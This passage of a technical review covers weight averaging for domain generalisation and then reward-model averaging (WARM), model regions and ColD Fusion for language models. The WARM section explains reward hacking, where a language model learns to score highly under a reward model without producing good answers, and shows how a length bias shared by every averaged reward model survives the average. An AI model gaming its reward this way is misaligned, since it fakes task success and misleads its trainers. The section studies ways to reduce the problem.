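|---|---|---|
| PACS, photos | +0.1 | +0.4 |
| PACS, art | +2.4 | +0.2 |
| PACS, cartoons | +4.7 | +1.6 |
| PACS, sketches | +5.5 | +1.5 |
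| OfficeHome, real photos | −0.3 | +0.1 |
| OfficeHome, product images | −0.1 | +0.4 |
| OfficeHome, art | +1.4 | +1.4 |
| OfficeHome, clipart | +1.0 | +2.1 |

Both columns are close to zero for photographs and mostly larger for drawings and paintings, the styles that the auxiliary data add to ImageNet. On PACS, auxiliary training clearly improved individual networks. One inter-trained run scored 89.0% there, slightly above the 88.7% of a soup of 20 plain runs, so the auxiliary images themselves probably account for much of ratatouille's success on PACS.

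Diversity could still explain the pattern, because networks should also disagree more on drawings than on photographs, which gives averaging more errors to correct. PACS photographs also leave less room for improvement, because the soup already scores 98.3% on them.

Other results suggest that diversity helps. Over all five datasets, the best-validated inter-trained run and the best-validated plain run have the same mean accuracy, 65.6%, but averaging adds 2.5 points for the inter-trained runs and 2.0 for the plain runs. This comparison is only suggestive because the best-validated run may not be typical of its pool. The gain from averaging inter-trained runs also differs greatly between datasets. It is half a point on PACS and 5.1 points on TerraIncognita.

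Auxiliary training on cell images from RxRx could improve a model average on OfficeHome, although the images look nothing like household objects. The small gain on Camelyon may also come from unrelated auxiliary data. If the auxiliary models for Camelyon were trained on DomainBed datasets, as in the main experiments, prior exposure to tissue images cannot explain the gain, because no DomainBed dataset contains them.

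On TerraIncognita, by contrast, relevance mattered more than variety, since the closely related iWildCam photographs worked better than several unrelated datasets.

None of the ratatouille experiments separates the two effects cleanly. Fuller and colleagues came closer with their self-supervised starting points, but they did not use DomainBed. A direct test would be to train the DomainNet auxiliary model on real photographs only. If ratatouille kept its gains on cartoons, sketches and clipart, similar auxiliary images could not be their main cause.

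### Criticism of the benchmark

Even plain fine-tuning uses outside images, because the network was pre-trained on ImageNet. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* that this pre-training leaks information about the test domains. Many held-out domains consist of ordinary photographs, and the network has already learned from similar images and labels. High accuracy on these domains may be a poor measure of how well the network generalises from the training domains.

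To test this, Yu and colleagues compared full fine-tuning with a linear probe on frozen ImageNet features. The linear probe depends more on pre-training and less on the training domains.

| Held-out data | Linear probe (%) | Full fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OfficeHome, mean | 67.9 | 65.5 |
| VLCS, mean | 76.0 | 77.1 |
| PACS, photos | 97.7 | 97.4 |
| PACS, sketches | 45.9 | 77.1 |

The linear probe tended to do relatively better on domains closer to ImageNet. On several photographic domains and on OfficeHome's art domain, accuracy also rose as Yu and colleagues froze more of the network.

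These results fit the leakage argument, but also the feature distortion that Kumar and colleagues described. Yu and colleagues recommend the strongest available pre-training when test performance is the goal, but they object to using the resulting scores to judge how well a method generalises from the training domains.

They therefore repeated the benchmark with self-supervised pre-training, which uses ImageNet's images without their labels. This removes only part of the overlap, but the linear probe no longer beat fine-tuning. They tested ten methods, including SWAD, which averages weights from a single training run.

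| Pre-training and network | Plain fine-tuning (%) | SWAD (%) | SWAD's rank out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| With labels, ResNet-50 | 69.6 | 72.9 | 1 |
| Without labels, ResNet-50 | 65.7 | 69.0 | 1 |
| Without labels, ViT-B/16 | 71.8 | 73.8 | 1 |

(These means replace TerraIncognita with NICO++, a set of photographs grouped by context, such as grass or water.)

Other methods changed rank considerably. Fishr, which seeks relations that hold in every training domain, fell from third to eighth on the ResNet-50. SWAD also ranked first when Yu and colleagues trained networks from random weights on the two largest datasets. This is the best defence of weight averaging against the leakage argument, because the advantage over plain fine-tuning remained without pre-training labels or without any pre-training.

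The answer applies only to averaging weights from a single training run. The ten methods did not include soups or ratatouille, and training from random weights would not test them well, because models from separate runs usually cannot be averaged unless they start from the same pre-trained weights. The criticism also applies more strongly to ratatouille than to soups, because ratatouille adds labelled images from other datasets, some of them in the same style as the test images.

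Researchers can also adapt their methods to a benchmark without training on its test images. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls benchmarking domain generalisation contradictory, because researchers repeatedly look at results on the "unseen" domain while developing a method. Yu and colleagues point out that even the hyperparameter range could reflect earlier test results. DiWA and ratatouille both took their narrow range from SWAD, which had already worked well on these datasets.

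Picking the better of uniform and greedy selection for each dataset after seeing the test scores would also inflate ratatouille's mean, from 68.1% to 68.4%. That gain is more than half as large as its lead over the soup. Ramé and colleagues avoid this choice by reporting results for both rules on every dataset.

Yu and colleagues recommend testing each trained model on several unseen domains, because it is harder to tune a model to all of them at once. On one group of NICO++ domains, choosing hyperparameters on test data raised accuracy by 1.26 points with one test domain, but by only 0.72 with three.

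They left TerraIncognita out because its results vary too much at random. In the ratatouille comparison, plain fine-tuning has a standard deviation of 1.8 points on this dataset and 4.2 on one of its camera locations. Ratatouille's mean lead over the soup stays at 0.5 points without TerraIncognita, but greedy ratatouille then beats uniform ratatouille, 72.6% to 72.2%. The case for uniform selection therefore depends heavily on the noisiest of the five datasets.

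### Larger pre-trained networks

Overlap with pre-training data is harder to avoid with CLIP, which learns from hundreds of millions of captioned images. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) studied how much DomainBed scores depend on this overlap. They used a ViT-B/16 from OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP trained on 400 million images.

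They first looked up the most similar pre-training image for each test image. This similarity only weakly predicted whether the fine-tuned model would be right. A better predictor was how well the network had already connected the image to its label, which they call alignment:

alignment = (image features · label features) / (‖image features‖ · ‖label features‖).

The label features come from a phrase such as "a photo of a dog", and both the image and label features come from the network before fine-tuning. Accuracy after fine-tuning was close to zero for images whose features aligned worst with their label features and nearly perfect for those that aligned best.

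Teterwak and colleagues divided the test images at an alignment of 0.21. They discarded images below 0.15, many of which had wrong labels, and images above 0.4, which often contained the label as written text. They trained the models on the complete datasets.

| Method, OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | All test images (%) | Well aligned (%) | Poorly aligned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 71.5 | 79.0 | 48.1 |
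| Plain fine-tuning | 65.5 | 71.1 | 47.0 |
| SWAD | 72.2 | 78.6 | 51.1 |
| Moving average along one run | 73.6 | 79.8 | 53.0 |
| MIRO | 75.0 | 81.7 | 52.4 |
| MIRO with moving average | 77.7 | 84.1 | 57.2 |
| CLIPood | 78.1 | 84.7 | 57.1 |
| Training that includes the test domain | 86.8 | 91.0 | 75.8 |

MIRO keeps the network's features close to those of the pre-trained model. CLIPood does something similar with its predictions and averages the fine-tuned weights with the pre-trained ones.

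The moving average gained 8.7 points over plain fine-tuning on well-aligned images and 6.0 on poorly aligned ones. Averaging therefore does more than preserve what CLIP learned in pre-training. However, it helped less on poorly aligned images, where it removed only 11% of the errors, compared with 30% on well-aligned ones. If poor alignment added only variance, we would expect averaging to help more on these images, so much of the remaining error may be bias.

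SWAD was two points less accurate than the simpler moving average on poorly aligned images. Teterwak and colleagues attribute this to using the training domains to choose which checkpoints to average, which can favour weights that fit those domains too closely. Greedy selection may have failed on TerraIncognita for a similar reason.

The moving average was 2.1 points more accurate overall than CLIP without fine-tuning, but only because accuracy on TerraIncognita rose from 33.2% to 50.7%. On the other four datasets, the moving average was between 0.1 and 3.4 points worse than CLIP, even though CLIP had not been trained on any DomainBed training images.

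On the ImageNet variants, the individual scores behind Buades and Lisani's averages for CLIP ViT-B/32 show a similar problem.

| Model | ImageNet-A (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | ImageNet-Sketch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP before fine-tuning | 31.8 | 67.7 | 42.2 |
| Better fine-tuned checkpoint | 25.0 | 59.2 | 41.4 |
| Mean of the two checkpoints | 26.0 | 61.3 | 43.5 |
| Model Stock | 32.4 | 67.1 | 47.1 |

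Averaging two fine-tuned checkpoints recovered only a small part of the performance lost in fine-tuning on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R. Model Stock, which also moves the weights back towards CLIP's pre-trained weights, recovered nearly all of the loss on ImageNet-R and slightly outperformed the pre-trained model on ImageNet-A. For networks like these, including the pre-trained weights in the average can help more than adding another fine-tuned model.

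Training that keeps returning to the original weights works only if the pre-trained network is already good at the task. Aminbeidokhti and colleagues point to iWildCam, the wildlife dataset from WILDS, where CLIP does poorly without fine-tuning. They argue that returning to the original weights prevents the network from adapting to this dataset, so their GMixout method lets the reference weights move during training. They also found that LoRA-based methods, which are competitive on DomainNet, were less effective on iWildCam.

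GMixout reportedly also works with networks pre-trained on images alone. Teterwak and colleagues focus on CLIP because state-of-the-art methods use it, and leave vision-only networks such as DINOv2 to future work.

### Current standings

Networks with stronger pre-training have scored higher than ratatouille on DomainBed. OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 scores 71.5% without fine-tuning, over three points more than ratatouille's best result with a ResNet-50, and CLIPood reaches 78.1%. These systems differ in pre-training data and architecture, so their scores do not show that CLIPood is a better way to fine-tune than ratatouille. Teterwak and colleagues did not include soups or ratatouille in their main comparison.

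DiWA is still a standard baseline. *High-Rate Mixout* (2025) compares its own method with weight averages and ensembles of 18 models on all five DomainBed datasets, using both a ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer. It describes these multi-model methods as generally state of the art and gives the computation needed to train several models as their main drawback, so much of the newer work tries to get the same benefit from a single training run.

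Other recent comparisons omit weight averaging. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) proposes a network of several specialised parts and reports 89.3% on PACS. Its PACS comparison does not include soups, DiWA or ratatouille, although ratatouille had scored 89.5% with uniform selection and 90.5% with greedy selection three years earlier. The methods can't be ranked from these scores because their training set-ups differ, but a method can place high in a recent table without having surpassed weight averaging.

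None of these later comparisons re-runs ratatouille on DomainBed, so the evidence for its half-point lead there still comes only from the original experiments. The method has some independent support from Fuller and colleagues, whose ratatouille for ImageNet beat an ordinary soup by 0.8 points on the corrupted images of LAION-C.

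## Averaging language models and reward models

Language models that share a pre-trained ancestor can be averaged in the same way. The most direct test of this under distribution shift is on reward models, which score a language model's answers. Developers train the language model to raise that score. This training shifts the answers away from those the reward model learned from, so the scores tend to become less reliable as training continues.

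### What a reward model learns

A reward model usually starts as a copy of a language model with a new last layer, which outputs a single number r(x, y) for a prompt x and an answer y. The training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, y⁺ and y⁻, where a judge preferred y⁺. Training minimises

−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

If the preferred answer scores 2 and the other scores 1, σ is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, σ is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31.

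A language model trained against this score can learn to produce answers that score highly without being good, a failure known as reward hacking. In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) attribute it to the distribution shift just described and to inconsistent labels. People often disagree about which answer is better. The labellers for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with human preferences, agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time.

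Earlier researchers used ensembles of reward models to reduce reward hacking. WARM (weight averaged reward models) instead uses one averaged network, which takes less compute to run.

### How WARM builds the average

1. Fine-tune a pre-trained language model on examples of good answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning, and save checkpoints along the way.
2. Attach a scoring layer trained as a linear probe. Every run gets the same one.
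3. Fine-tune M reward models on the same preference data, varying the order of the data, the learning rate and the dropout.
4. Average their weights, φ_WARM = (1/M) · (φ₁ + … + φ_M), and use the result as the only reward model.

The runs in step 3 can all start from the last checkpoint of step 1, as in a model soup, or from different checkpoints, a variant that Ramé and colleagues call Baklava. In their experiments, supervised fine-tuning lasted 12,000 training steps, and the reward models started from the weights after 8,000, 10,000 or 12,000. Much earlier checkpoints would have made the reward models far less accurate.

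Baklava is similar to ratatouille but needs no auxiliary tasks or extra training, because the supervised run has to take place anyway. However, its starting points were all trained on the same data, so they probably differ less than models trained on separate tasks.

### Accuracy on unfamiliar summaries

Ramé and colleagues tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts. The training summaries came from versions of GPT-3. A large language model, PaLM-L, chose the better summary in each pair, and saw the pair in both orders because the order can influence the choice. Earlier work had found that choices made this way match human choices about as well as people's choices match each other. The reward models were much smaller PaLM networks.

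The OOD test set contains 92,000 pairs of summaries written by several other PaLM models, some only pre-trained and others also trained with supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The summaries are therefore new in style and quality, but the task and labelling procedure stay the same. This is close to a diversity shift, where DiWA's error formula predicts that averaging should help. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the preferred summary gets the higher score.

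WARM averages four kinds of reward-model pair: two checkpoints from one run, two runs that differ only in data order, two runs with different learning rates, and two runs from different supervised checkpoints. The averages met the strict condition for linear mode connectivity and were about as accurate as ensembles, or slightly more accurate. Averaging helped least with checkpoints from one run, so the WARM method uses separate runs. The gains were small, with all accuracies in these comparisons between about 75.8% and 76.5%.

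A separate test used a Baklava average to choose among generated summaries. The average did better than either of its members and their ensemble. The test included no average of two runs from the same checkpoint, so it does not show how much the different starting points contributed.

For the main experiments, Ramé and colleagues trained ten reward models, ranked them by accuracy on the OOD pairs and averaged the best two, the best six or all ten. This ranking would not be allowed in DomainBed, because it uses labelled examples from the shifted distribution. They chose the best single reward model in the same way, so comparing it with the averaged models is reasonably fair. Without such labels, both approaches could do worse.

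### Training on wrong labels

Ramé and colleagues swapped the labels of 25% of the training pairs to imitate inconsistent preferences. They then compared weight averages with ensembles of the same two reward models.

| Pairs of summaries | Weight average compared with ensemble |
|---|---|
| Training pairs with swapped labels | matches the wrong labels less often |
| Training pairs with correct labels | slightly less accurate |
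| ID validation pairs | similar or slightly more accurate |
| OOD pairs | more accurate |

A low score in the first row is good because it means the network has memorised fewer of the errors. The paper calls the OOD advantage large, but in its main example all the OOD accuracies are within one percentage point of each other. The difference on the swapped labels is clearer.

The proposed explanation extends Lin and colleagues' simplified network. If each run learns a given feature with probability p, then as the number of runs grows, the feature's weight approaches p in an ensemble and p² in a weight average, because weight averaging scales the feature by p in the featuriser and again in the classifier. For example, if 90% of runs learn one feature and 30% learn another of equal strength, the first counts three times as much as the second in the ensemble (0.9 against 0.3) and nine times as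 much in the weight average (0.81 against 0.09). Ramé and colleagues suggest that the weight becomes pᴸ when networks with L layers are averaged.

According to this explanation, each run memorises wrong labels using incidental details that other runs don't pick up, so averaging the weights suppresses those details. This experiment swapped labels at random. If labellers consistently made the same mistake, every run could learn it, p would be close to 1, and squaring it would change little.

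### Using the averaged reward

A more accurate reward model is useful only if it leads to better answers. The simplest way to use one is best-of-N sampling, which generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Ramé and colleagues generated up to eight summaries per post with a PaLM model and up to 1,000 with T5. They judged the chosen summaries with PaLM-L and with a larger control reward model, which was pre-trained separately and was 80.1% accurate on the OOD pairs.

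The control model scored the summaries chosen by the average of two reward models higher than those chosen by either member or their ensemble, and the average of six did better still. PaLM-L preferred WARM's choices over randomly chosen summaries up to 92.5% of the time. Picking a single reward model is hard. With T5, for example, the reward model ranked second on the OOD pairs chose better summaries than the one ranked first.

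Reinforcement learning is a harder test, because the language model keeps changing in whatever direction raises the score. A penalty discourages it from moving too far from its starting point. In these runs, the control score rose and then collapsed, the sign of reward hacking. Averaging two reward models delayed the collapse and raised the peak, and averaging six had a larger effect on both. Averaging all ten delayed the collapse further but did not raise the peak any higher, perhaps because the last four were less accurate.

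The main comparison is between a language model trained for 3,500 steps against the average of six reward models and one trained for 3,000 steps against the best single reward model. PaLM-L rated the first model's summaries better 79.4% of the time. The first model also won 99.8% of the time against the language model from before reinforcement learning.

Several features of the design limit what these figures mean:

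- PaLM-L supplied the training labels as well as the verdicts. If it favours something that people don't, the reward models can learn the same preference and the win rate will count it as a success.
- The ensemble had only two members, because larger ones took too much compute. The fair comparison is with the average of two, which also did better than the ensemble on the control score.
- The best penalty was weaker for WARM than for a single reward model. The main experiment used one setting for both, which may not show the single model at its best.

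The experiments also use only one summarisation dataset and small PaLM networks, so they do not measure the gain for today's much larger models.

### Errors that all members share

Ramé and colleagues warn that if every reward model relies mainly on length, their average will probably do so too. A made-up example shows how this differs from an error peculiar to one model. Summary A deserves a score of 2.0, and summary B, which is longer, deserves 1.5. Three reward models score A correctly but make errors of +0.9, −0.2 and −0.1 on B.

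| Score for B | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate errors only | 2.4 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| With 0.6 added for length | 3.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.3 |

In the first row, model 1 wrongly scores B higher, but the mean score correctly puts A first. In the second row, the mean score also puts B first. In DiWA's formula, the higher scores for longer summaries count as bias, so adding more reward models with the same bias would not help, and reinforcement learning would push the language model towards longer summaries.

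Possible remedies include retraining the last layer and using training objectives that penalise reliance on unstable cues. Unlike a weight average, an ensemble can also combine reward models with different architectures and pre-training, which might not share the bias. Disagreement between the ensemble's members can also serve as a warning, although earlier work found that simply averaging their scores often works about as well.

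### Averaging across text datasets

The reward models that WARM averages all learn the same task from the same dataset. In *Knowledge is a Region in Weight Space for Finetuned Language Models*, Gueta, Venezian and colleagues (2023) studied the weight space between language models fine-tuned on different datasets. They fine-tuned RoBERTa many times and compared the directions in which its weights moved from their pre-trained values.

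Grouping runs by direction alone identified which of 12 datasets they had trained on with 98% accuracy, and the type of task (inference, topic or sentiment) with 90% accuracy. In a separate check that varied the amount of data from 200 to 3,000 examples, the groups reflected the kind of data rather than the amount. *Extracting information from fine-tuned weights* also reports that fine-tuned weights contain information about the fine-tuning data.

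Gueta and colleagues then interpolated between pairs of models:

| Datasets used to fine-tune the two models | Pairs | Datasets used for testing |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI and MNLI | 10 | MNLI |
| MNLI and ESNLI, both inference | 25 | a family of inference datasets |
| MNLI and SST2, inference and sentiment | 25 | 12 varied datasets |

In all three cases, the models in between had a mean loss similar to or lower than that of the models at the ends. Randomly weighted averages of whole groups also performed well, but moving past the fine-tuned models could quickly produce a poor network.

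The third comparison includes datasets that neither model had trained on. For each model and test dataset, Gueta and colleagues froze the featuriser and trained a new classifier on that dataset's training examples, so the test data were ID. The results therefore show that averaged features remain useful for new tasks, but not how well they work under distribution shift.

This method may also explain why they found no sign of the barriers that Juneja and colleagues found between some MNLI models. A new classifier can adapt to the averaged features, and a mean over many pairs can hide a few bad ones.

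The centre of such a region is also a good starting point for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning from an average of existing models, which is fusing with models chosen from the same region, did at least as well as starting from the pre-trained weights on 11 of 12 datasets, with a mean gain of 3.06 points.

### Fusing in repeated rounds

Don-Yehiya, Venezian and colleagues (2022), in *ColD Fusion*, turned fusing into a cycle. Contributors download a shared model, fine-tune it on their own private datasets and send back the weights. A central repository averages them, and the result becomes the shared model for the next round:

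θ_{i+1} = (1/C) · (θ_i¹ + … + θ_i^C),

where θ_iᶜ is contributor c's model after round i, and C is the number of contributors.

An example with one weight shows the benefit of repeated fusing. Suppose the shared weight starts at 10 and two contributors have best values of 0 and 4. In each round, each contributor moves the shared weight halfway to its own best value, and the mean of the two results becomes the new shared weight. The first round gives 5 and 7, with a mean of 6, which is where a single round of fusing would stop. Further rounds give 4, 3 and 2.5, approaching 2, the best compromise between the two.

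In the main experiment, eight datasets contributed in each of 30 rounds. Don-Yehiya and colleagues then fine-tuned the shared model separately on each of 35 datasets. Mean accuracy was up to 2.33 points higher than when fine-tuning began from plain RoBERTa. Starting from a model fused only once gained 0.92 points, and starting from one trained on all the datasets together gained 1.62. (In the version that Don-Yehiya and colleagues published at a conference in 2023, the gain for ColD Fusion is 2.19.)

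Three small datasets (CB, COPA and RTE) gained between 14 and 21 points each and account for about 60% of the total improvement. The other 32 gained 1.1 points on average. Plain RoBERTa scored 47% on COPA, which is no better than guessing because each question has two options. Much of the benefit may therefore come from preventing failed runs on small datasets, as Phang and colleagues found with inter-training.

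To test the shared model on new tasks, Don-Yehiya and colleagues built it from 24 datasets and held out 12, rotating the groups so that every dataset was held out once. After full fine-tuning, the shared model was as good a starting point for the unseen datasets as for the seen ones. With only 100 labelled examples from each unseen dataset, its gain over RoBERTa reached 6.73 points.

As in the region experiments, an "unseen" dataset is one that was not used in the averaging stage. The final model still trains on examples from that dataset before it is tested on it, so the tests measure how well the shared model adapts, and the test data are in-distribution. Like ordinary fusing, ColD Fusion averages models before the target task rather than after.

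### Robustness and combined skills are different aims

Much of the work on merging language models has another goal, which is to combine several skills in one network. *FusionBench* (2024) compares methods for doing this on image and text tasks. Its results for individual language models show what the merged network has to achieve:

| Fine-tuned on | CoLA score | MNLI score |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 73.7 | 56.6 |
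| CoLA | 80.2 | 53.9 |
| MNLI | 73.7 | 88.5 |

If merging the two fine-tuned models gave 78 on CoLA and 85 on MNLI, the merge would be a success, because one network could replace two with little loss. A model soup, by contrast, would be a failure if it scored below every member on their common task.

Averaging also affects the weights differently in the two cases. Runs on the same task share much of what they learn, and the mean keeps the shared part at full strength while shrinking what is specific to each run. If eight models learn eight unrelated skills, the mean keeps only an eighth of each model's update. Skill merging has to preserve the differences that a soup is meant to cancel, so a method can do well at one and badly at the other.

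Jin et al. (2023), in *Dataless Knowledge Fusion by Merging Weights of Language Models*, merge models trained on different datasets into one intended to work across all their domains and on OOD data. Without using the training data, they choose merging coefficients that keep the merged model's predictions close to those of the individual models. They report better results than ensembling.

Only the OOD part of such an evaluation bears on robustness.
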